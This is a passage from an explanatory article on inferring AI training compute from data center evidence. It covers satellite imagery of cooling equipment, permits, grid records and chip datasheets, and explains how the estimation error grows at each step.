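# Estimating AI Capability from Data Centers: How the Error Grows at Each Step

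## The steps from a building to a capability, and how to state the error at each

Estimating AI capability from data centers means inferring what an AI model can do from evidence about the buildings where it was trained. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat. Much of the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An outsider who knows nothing about the model can therefore start with the site's power and work from there to the model's capability. Each inference adds its own error, and some of these errors are far larger than others.

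### Who makes such estimates

The most detailed open estimates come from researchers. The research institute Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a database of large AI data centers for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists users with narrower purposes: governments that want to track foreign competition and the strain on their grids, AI developers that want to track their rivals' construction, and residents who want to know whether a company follows its permits.

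Regulators need more exact estimates, because the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a regulator could estimate the number of operations from the energy a training run consumed and compare it with the number the company declared. Inspectors under an international agreement on AI development, which is still hypothetical, would have to make the estimate without the company's help. After the US–China summit of September 2026, the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to arrange notification of incidents, not comprehensive governance.

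Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists study acknowledges that imagery can't show the chips inside a building, but defends it as a check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. Later work weakens the objection about power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, though the institute also draws on permits and company statements. The objection about chips is stronger, because where no document names the chips, Epoch AI infers the type from which chips the company owned when the site opened.

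### The quantities in order

The full chain runs as follows:

site → IT power → chips → peak FLOP/s → achieved FLOP/s → training compute → effective compute → loss → task performance

Each arrow is one step, an inference with its own evidence and its own error.

The site is a building or a campus of several buildings. Its IT power is the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, in megawatts (MW), excluding cooling and other building loads. Announcements often give the total facility power instead, which Epoch AI puts at typically 1.3 times the IT power. The ratio of total facility power capacity to IT power capacity is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Companies usually publish a PUE based on energy used over a period, which tends to be slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on a few hot days.

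The relevant chips are AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which perform many similar calculations at once. Generations of chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak 8-bit speed. "8-bit" refers to how much space each number takes up. Halving that space makes the numbers less precise and typically doubles the speed.

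FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is a count of the operations done, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 (about two million billion) 8-bit operations per second.

That peak comes from the chip's datasheet. Real training falls short of it because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model's training requires. Peak speed multiplied by utilization gives the achieved FLOP/s.

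Training compute is the total FLOP used in the training run that produces a model, excluding the experiments that preceded the run. The run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalize bad ones.

Two careful people can report different computation totals for the same model without either making a mistake, because what counts as part of a training run is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, and Erben and colleagues do the same. They differ on synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data if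 the data is not public, including samples the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues would exclude it under their own principles, though they acknowledge that the preamble of the AI Act names it.

The remaining three quantities describe what the computation achieved. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it improves with better methods or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year or model, which has to be stated for the figure to be interpretable. For example, if a developer needs half as much compute as last year's methods required for the same result, its efficiency relative to last year is 2, and 10^25 FLOP of training counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

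Loss is a model's average prediction error on text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and training compute grow. They describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss or performance to those quantities.

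By "capability", most people mean task performance, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the programming jobs it can finish. Task performance has become harder to infer from loss. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when people use the model. Loss measures prediction error on ordinary text, so it may not reflect either of these.

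### The hardware part as a formula

Everything from the chips to the training compute is multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time × share of the site used by the run

The first four factors are standard. The European Commission gives providers the same formula as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is utilization. One of its worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission uses the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization, which gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the 8-bit speed by mistake would double the result.

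For a developer, N is the number of chips that worked on the run. An outside observer has only the number of chips in the building, so the formula needs a fifth factor, the share of those chips that worked on the run. The owner may have rented half of them to someone else or be using them to answer users' questions. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, since rental arrangements are often secret. The share can also change from month to month, as can the number of chips on a campus that opens in stages. The observer then applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If a run uses two campuses, the observer does the same for each campus.

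For most language models, developers can also calculate training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Neither number is visible from outside the building, so outside estimates have to rely on the hardware.

### Why the errors are factors

An 80% error factor of k means there is an 80% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. Epoch AI's 80% error factor for IT power is 1.4, so an estimate of 100 MW has an 80% range of about 71 to 140 MW. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, and a factor of about 3.2 is half an order of magnitude.

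For small errors, percentages do equally well. Ten percent either way and a factor of 1.1 describe almost the same range. The two begin to separate at around 30%, which happens to be the margin that the European Commission allows providers when they report their training compute. Thirty percent below the estimate is a division by 1.43, while thirty percent above it is a multiplication by only 1.3. (That margin is also a useful yardstick. A company with full access to its own records gets about as much room for its whole training compute as an outsider needs for the IT power alone, although the Commission's margin limits a provider's best judgment and is not an 80% range.)

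Plus-or-minus percentages are misleading when the error is as large as 50%. Suppose an observer estimates that 1,000 chips ran for 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days, and puts plus or minus 50% on both numbers. The lowest product is 500 × 50, or 25,000 chip-days, and the highest is 1,500 × 150, or 225,000. The estimate may therefore be four times too high but only 2.25 times too low, an asymmetry the observer didn't intend. With plus or minus 100%, the range reaches down to zero chips, and with plus or minus 200% it includes negative numbers of chips. An estimate that may be three times too high or three times too low cannot be written this way.

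If both numbers instead have an error factor of 2, the chips range from 500 to 2,000, the days from 50 to 200, and the product from 25,000 to 400,000 chip-days, a factor of 4 in each direction. Error factors combine the same way in division, which observers often use to get the number of chips from the power of the site and the power each chip needs. The factor of 4 is the worst case. The 80% error factor of the product is smaller because independent errors seldom both reach their limits on the same side.

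### Errors that a factor does not describe

An error factor expresses uncertainty about a quantity that has a definite but unknown value, such as the chips' utilization. The true value may be above or below the estimate, so independent errors partly cancel when estimates for many sites are added.

An undiscovered site causes a different kind of error. It is left out of the estimate of a country's or company's total computing capacity, which can only make the total too low, and better estimates of the known sites cannot correct the omission. When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI now estimates its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Not all of the remaining capacity is at undiscovered sites, since Epoch AI gives priority to large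 and recent sites. It can estimate the size of the gap only because chip sales provide an independent total.

The same distinction applies in regulation. Erben and colleagues separate companies that under-report a training run from companies that never declare one. They propose comparing several estimates of the same run to catch under-reporting, and looking for large clusters to find undeclared runs. Undeclared runs are harder to find if developers spread training over many smaller clusters, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises for inspectors.

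Some assumptions are shared by every estimate. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI needs the ratio of a site's IT power to the power of its AI servers alone. It uses 1.14 for all chip types, based on expert advice and the reference design of one Nvidia server. This is sensible, but if the true ratio were 1.25, every chip count that relied on it would be almost 10% too high. Averaging over a thousand sites would not reduce that error, and a narrow spread among the estimates would not show that it was small.

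Large mistakes of this kind tend to be obvious. Epoch AI applied its model of cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. An assumption that is wrong by a tenth, or even by a third, still gives a plausible result, so the observer has to look for the error by comparing the result with a source that does not share the assumption.

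### The example campus

A hypothetical campus with 300 MW of IT power shows how large these errors can be. This is a realistic size, well above the data centers under 100 MW that Epoch AI considers easy to miss and well below the campuses that now exceed a gigawatt. The observer must infer or assume everything else, from the type of chip to the length of the training run. The observer already knows about this campus, so an undiscovered site affects the estimate only if the developer used one for the same training run.

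## Estimating a site's power capacity from imagery, permits and grid records

### Finding and recognizing the site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases, then turns to satellite images. A story may name only a county, as with Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers looked there for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognized them because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

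A permit can reveal a site before its owners announce it. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes such a case at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI now uses an eight-building campus. Crusoe, which built the campus, applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas power plant there five months before OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate project. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computer systems, dates the application to January 2025, the month of the announcement. But Cleanview reports that construction of the turbines began in December 2024, which fits the earlier date better. Imagery is a poor way to find a site without a lead, because even the largest data centers may look too generic for an analyst to pick out, according to the Federation of American Scientists study.

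Three features visible in imagery distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators form rows of smaller boxes along the walls, without fans but sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying these features requires a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or better.

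Substations, turbines and cooling fans can each be missing from satellite images. Substations in China and the Gulf states are often inside buildings. At Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (then called xAI), no substation or turbine was visible at first. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) traced its power to a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi. Amazon's standard data center design is harder to assess because it has no obvious outdoor fans, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design.

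### Dating the construction

Large campuses open one building at a time, so the observer needs a date for each building. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, show when land clearing starts and when a roof goes on. Later stages of construction require sharper images and some judgment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* treats the first two buildings of that Nebraska site as operational six and eight months after their roofs were complete, because the equipment around them also looked finished.

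Some images show that a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on colored smears over the cooling fans at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The smears appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and the fan blades move in between. Condensed water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked in front of a building are also signs.

Company announcements are a worse guide to dates. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A press release of April 2025 described the steel structures as complete. The Federation of American Scientists study found that parts of the foundation were still missing in an image taken eighteen days before the release, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges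 that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Either way, the same press release had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

Observers can also count buildings as operating too early. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight Abilene buildings were operating. Five days later Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of two buildings. The other two had looked complete from outside since March, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates their opening to late May. In September the count was too low instead. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows the increase only on October 28. For those seven weeks the listed capacity was about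 a third too low. In both cases the estimate for each building was sound, and the error came from the number of buildings. While a campus is growing, the building count can affect the capacity estimate more than anything the observer learns from the fans.

### From fans to megawatts

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove that heat at full load on the hottest day. Cooling capacity is therefore a guide to the largest IT load a building can support. Estimating it starts with identifying the type of equipment, because fans of the same size correspond to very different amounts of heat removed in different types. Cooling towers evaporate water. Air-cooled chillers blow air across coils of circulating refrigerant, and dry coolers and air-cooled condensers also reject heat to the air without evaporating water.

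Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted the relationship between capacity and features visible from above. For an air-cooled chiller it uses the number of fans, and it has a separate model for cooling towers. Fan diameter and the floor area of the unit also help. With the capacity of one unit in hand, the rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

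total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The estimate divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run their own very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. Most of the evidence for these defaults concerns yearly averages. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical rented facility, and Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025. Air cooling needs a higher value than evaporative cooling.

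The peak PUE also matters when the observer starts from a published figure, because companies do not always make clear whether they mean IT power or facility power. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reported 1.4 GW of IT power, from which Epoch AI estimated about 2 GW for the whole facility. A reader who mistook the 1.4 GW for facility power and divided it by a peak PUE of 1.4 would have estimated only 1 GW of IT power.

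Google's Omaha site provides a test of the first conversion, from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts one cooling-tower ton for every 3 gallons per minute, so this flow corresponds to 48,160 tons. At 4,396 watts per ton, that is 211.7 MW, within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

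The permit confirmed the towers' rated capacity, but IT power depends on how much of that capacity the servers need, so the 1% error does not apply to IT power. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Omaha has only 79 MW of IT power. If the seven towers serve one such building, their rated capacity is 2.7 times the load. Heat from lighting and power supplies can't explain a gap of that size, but it might be explained by spare towers or by ratings that assume easier conditions than a Nebraska summer.

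### What permits and grid records show

In the United States, local authorities often publish permit applications online. Air-quality permits are among the most useful because data centers normally have many diesel backup generators, which pollute. The permit lists how many generators the site may have and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole data center, in which case the generators' total capacity is close to the facility's peak power. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes much smaller than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

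Lockwood describes the 360 MW gas plant at Abilene as backup power. The campus's eight buildings need about 147 MW of facility power each, or nearly 1.2 GW in total, so an estimate based on the plant alone would be less than a third of the site's requirement. Cleanview quotes Crusoe as saying that it draws mainly on the grid. In its *Vulcan Weekly Research Stargate Progress 860M Update*, the satellite analysis company SynMax reported seeing exhaust from only one of the ten generator units.

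The turbines at a site may differ from those its permits allow. The Mississippi plant that supplies Colossus 2 in Memphis received a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. According to Cleanview, none of the 41 was there in mid-May. Satellite images instead showed an estimated 59 other turbines, many on trailers, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines at the older Colossus site, also in Memphis, where the permits covered 15. The company later removed the extra turbines, and an image from October shows 12.

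Building permits and tax agreements describe what a company plans to build. A state filing gave December 24, 2025, as the expected completion date for the second Abilene building, and satellite images are consistent with that date. The fourth building was due by March 2026, when it looked complete but was not fully running. Tax agreements, such as the one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas, record commitments that a company made in exchange for lower taxes, but like any plan, these can change, even after construction begins. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 crews were regrading part of the land for a different design with nine buildings.

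Grid records overstate capacity by far more, because requesting power is much cheaper than building a data center. In May 2026, ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, was tracking requests to connect about 438 GW of large loads, about 89% of it for data centers. By comparison, the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers worldwide have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that utilities will supply only about 28% of the 1,066 GW that data center developers have requested nationwide, according to Techstrong IT.

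Data centers that do open also use less power than their owners requested. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) found that the load of data centers with in-service dates from 2022 to 2024 was 49.8% of the requested amount. New large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average. ERCOT now routinely discounts the requests it receives, and it describes its latest forecast, compiled partly from customers' requests, as ["not a prediction of what will be built"]. Halving the request for a particular campus would not reliably estimate its load, because the 49.8% is an average and may reflect half-empty halls at one site and generous safety margins at another.

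### Capacity and the power actually drawn

One campus can have several correct power figures at once. Planned capacity is what the owner intends to build. Installed capacity is what the equipment on site can support, and energized capacity is the part of it with a live power supply. Power draw is what the site uses at a given moment.

Power figures for the Abilene campus depend on whether they count planned, energized or operational capacity. OpenAI planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW and then dropped the expansion, which left a plan for 1.2 GW of facility power. According to Cleanview, the first 200 MW was energized in September 2025. Epoch AI counts only the first building, with 103 MW of IT power, as operational at that time and adds the second in late December. Both could be right, since a building can have power for months before all of its servers are in place.

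Average power consumption is even lower, typically 60–80% of capacity at the data centers Epoch AI covers, by its estimate, because of idle time and maintenance. Treating the average load on a site's electricity bill as its maximum would therefore underestimate capacity by 20–40%. Empty racks reduce consumption further. For the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips the buildings could hold by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

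Thermal imagery helps distinguish working equipment from equipment that is only installed. On August 20, 2026, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater because another commercial tracker still listed the halls as under construction, although Microsoft had already announced that the facility was operational. The flight provided evidence independent of Microsoft without anyone entering the site, though SynMax sells such evidence. Satellites are beginning to offer similar data. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A warm roof or chiller shows that a building is running, but converting its temperature into megawatts would require another model, which would add its own error.

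To estimate how many chips a site has, an observer wants the IT capacity that is installed and energized, because planned capacity includes chips that do not exist yet and power draw varies with the chips' workload.

### How large the error is

Epoch AI gives several different measures of the error in its power estimates. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be up to twice or half what the model predicts, depending on the conditions and settings under which the owner runs the equipment, which can't be seen in satellite images. In practice, the estimates have been closer. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, and where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. A further analysis led to the 80% error factor of 1.4.

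The range of 77% to 118% is less trustworthy than it first seems. The largest error was bigger before the researchers tuned the model, using both the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model tuned to a set of sites normally does better on those sites than on new ones. How much better depends on how many sites there were and how freely the researchers adjusted the model. Some of the reference values are also estimates. If a wrong assumption about the servers makes the IT power inferred from a chip count too high, tuning the cooling model to match it will reproduce the mistake.

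The 80% range, a factor of 1.4, leaves some room for this. It is wider than the worst error in the check, where the prediction was 77% of the reference value, or too low by a factor of 1.3. The extra width corrects in the right direction, but only tests on new sites can show whether it is enough.

Colossus 2 allows a rough check of estimates based on cooling equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 chillers on September 8 and also estimates 200 MW. SpaceX later stated in a filing for its share offering that the first group of chips had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds networking and other equipment to reach 239 MW of IT power. If that interpretation is right, the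 chiller-based estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1.2, unless the company installed more chillers before the chips came online in October. That is reasonably accurate for an estimate from satellite imagery. The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than the filing because both had to assume the capacity of each chiller.

The older Colossus site was harder to judge because it uses both cooling towers and chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations for it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The local utility gave more exact figures. It said an existing substation supplied 8 MW and a new one supplied 142 MW, and it announced a further 150 MW. The study's author had already guessed 150 MW for the third substation because it looked about as large as the second.

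Epoch AI assembled six estimates of the facility power of one building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports, others from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent value. If the highest estimate were correct, 147 MW would be too low by a factor of 1.3.

Oracle's statement in September 2026 supports the lower figure. Oracle gave 618 MW for six buildings, or 103 MW each, which matches the IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Facility power of 147 MW per building would then imply a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for an air-cooled site in Texas. The match makes a misprint or a misunderstanding unlikely, but neither figure was metered, and both may come from the same design documents because the two companies work on the same project.

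Confusing condensers with cooling towers at Fairwater caused a much larger error. Epoch AI now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building, so the original estimate of 1.5 GW was about four times too high, or about three times if it referred to the whole facility. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* counts 172 fans there, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, or about 2 MW of IT power per fan. Omaha's cooling towers evaporate water, and each of their slightly smaller fans corresponds to more than 5 MW.

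An observer looking to confirm the implausible 1.5 GW figure could have found support in grid planning. Epoch AI notes that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant, where Fairwater stands. That is about twice the 737 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects from the first two buildings together. The 450 MW data center that Lockwood identifies with Fairwater from photographs is a better match, since multiplying 369 MW of IT power by the hyperscaler default of 1.2 gives 443 MW for the facility.

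An error this large hardly fits an 80% error factor of 1.4. If errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that factor would mean about one estimate in 120 was wrong by more than a factor of 2, and one in 35,000 by more than a factor of 3. Yet the estimate for one of the 96 sites was off by this much before the researchers corrected it. The figure of 1.4 is credible for a site with several sources, where someone has checked the type of cooling and whether the answer makes sense. For a site with no permits and unfamiliar equipment, a factor of 2 would be a more prudent starting point.

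### Sites outside the United States and sites nobody has found

The method also works outside the United States, though with fewer documents to support it. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones, and Epoch AI judged that the western and southern zones have enough cooling equipment for AI and the northern zone does not. A local government notice helped to date a further building, much as a permit would have in the United States. Epoch AI's log shows that in November 2026 it lowered its estimate of the campus's IT power from 184 to 170 MW. On the same day, it lowered its power estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 199 to 197 MW, but cut its estimate of that site's computing capacity by almost half. This suggests that outsiders can estimate a building's power fairly well and still be unsure what computing equipment it contains.

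Coverage is uneven partly because many governments do not publish permits, and partly because Epoch AI tends to miss small sites, which it acknowledges could add up to a significant amount of computing. It sets a lower bar for including sites outside the United States, to make the database less weighted toward American sites. Some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them.

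On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the known sites covered 45% of worldwide capacity. This puts the worldwide total at about 2.2 times the capacity of those sites, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.3 times. The uncertainty about missing sites is thus larger than the uncertainty about the power of a typical known site. It is also slow to shrink, because new data centers keep adding to the total. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the coverage as 44% with 86 sites, and the database had grown to 96 sites by the time coverage reached 45%.

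### The estimate for the example campus

The example assumes that the observer estimates the hypothetical campus at 300 MW of IT power. Applying Epoch AI's 80% error factor of 1.4 gives a range of 214 to 420 MW. The example also assumes that every building is complete and energized, which rules out the mistake made at Abilene of counting a building too early.

The corresponding facility power is 360 MW if the owner is a hyperscaler and 420 MW with the default for other companies. Since 420 MW is also the upper end of the range for IT power, an observer who mistook a company's announced 420 MW of facility power for IT power would overestimate IT power by the full error factor from that mistake alone.

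## Estimating the chips and their peak speed from the power

### From megawatts to chips

To get from a site's IT power to its number of AI chips, an observer divides by the power that each chip accounts for. That is more than the chip itself draws, because every chip needs supporting equipment. Epoch AI uses this formula:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × other IT overhead)

Chip power is the thermal design power on the datasheet, roughly the most that one chip can draw continuously. Server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power to the power of its AI chips, and it accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. The other IT overhead, a ratio of 1.14, accounts for equipment outside the AI servers.

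For the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100), the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so the server overhead alone is about 1.53. At 1,200 W each, the 72 chips draw 86 kW. Their servers draw 132 kW including the chips, and the rack with its share of the other equipment draws 150 kW, so the AI chips use less than 60% of the IT power.

Epoch AI calculates the server overhead of other Nvidia chips from their datasheets. For every other company's servers it uses the 1.74, which is a guess, but an error in it probably wouldn't change the estimate much. If the right figure for a Google server were 1.6, the chip count would be 8% too low.

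The thermal design power can also vary. Nvidia's (2026) Blackwell datasheet lists the GB200's as "configurable up to 1,200 W". An owner who capped the chips at 1,000 W could fit 20% more into the same building, though each might run more slowly under heavy load.

Occasionally a company discloses the number and type of chips it has installed. The observer can then run the formula backwards to get the IT power, and Epoch AI trusts this result more than an estimate from cooling equipment.

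### Choosing the right speed from the datasheet

The next calculation is a single multiplication:

peak FLOP/s = chips × datasheet speed

Choosing a peak speed is difficult because a datasheet gives several for the same chip. For one GB200 chip, Nvidia lists 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 10 × 10^15 with 8-bit and 20 × 10^15 with 4-bit. All three assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The speeds without sparsity, called "dense" speeds, are half as high. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists the same dense values.

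To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. The right peak speed for a GB200 is then 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the largest number in the table would make the estimate four times too high.

Dividing by two does not always remove the effect of sparsity. For the newer GB300 rack, Nvidia lists a 4-bit speed of 1,440 × 10^15 operations per second with sparsity and 1,080 × 10^15 without, which is only a quarter less. The same table lists 720 × 10^15 for 8-bit floating-point numbers and 24 × 10^15 for 8-bit integers, so confusing the two 8-bit formats would cause a thirtyfold error.

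Some mistakes that distort an estimate in FLOP/s cancel out in H100-equivalents. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. According to a footnote in its datasheet, the speed without sparsity is half that, which is the 1.979 × 10^15 in the definition. An observer who uses the speeds with sparsity for both chips still gets the right ratio between them. Using the wrong number format for both chips usually cancels out too because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out, switching formats changes the speed of most chips in the same proportion. But using the speed with sparsity for the new chip and without it for the H100 doubles the estimate in H100-equivalents too.

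Chip counts can also be ambiguous. "GB200" can refer to a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, so Nvidia's rack holds 36 superchips or 72 GPUs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also counted each Blackwell GPU as two because its package contains two pieces of silicon, which brings the count for the same rack to 144. When industry sources mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI finds that they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The site's power can help show which unit is being counted, since 50,000 GPUs need about 104 MW of IT power and 50,000 superchips need about 209 MW. That difference is often large enough to see even in an estimate from satellite images.

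### Why the chip generation matters most

A careful analyst can avoid all of these mistakes. It is harder to find out which generation of chips is in the building, and Google's Omaha site shows how much the generation matters. Epoch AI assigns every building there the same 79 MW of IT power, so any difference in computing between them comes from the chips.

| Building | Opening | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
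|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The site now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. With all five buildings it would have 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt, which is 2.7 times as many. These averages understate the difference between buildings, because the projection assumes that the older ones keep their old chips. Building 3 has 2.8 times the computing of building 1, and building 5 would have ten times that of building 1. By comparison, the error factor for power is 1.4.

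These figures are estimates. Epoch AI inferred the chip types at Omaha, and in May 2026 the land for the last two buildings was cleared but still empty. The projected tenfold gap could turn out to be sixfold or fifteenfold. The gap among the three finished buildings is more certain because it is based on chips that Google already has.

Such differences change the ranking of the largest sites. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has a fifth less power, at 824 MW, but a quarter more computing capacity, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

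### Inferring the generation from the owner

When Epoch AI infers chip types from ownership, it assumes that chips enter service one quarter after their sale. It therefore assigns Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7, to a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026.

This works better because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the figures for how many chips each company buys are also estimates. Nvidia has disclosed only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The analysts' estimates can be quite inaccurate.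 The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it bought that many.

Knowing who owns a data center may not be enough to identify its type of chip either. About three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and the rest comes from other chips. Company-wide purchases do not show which chips went to which building.

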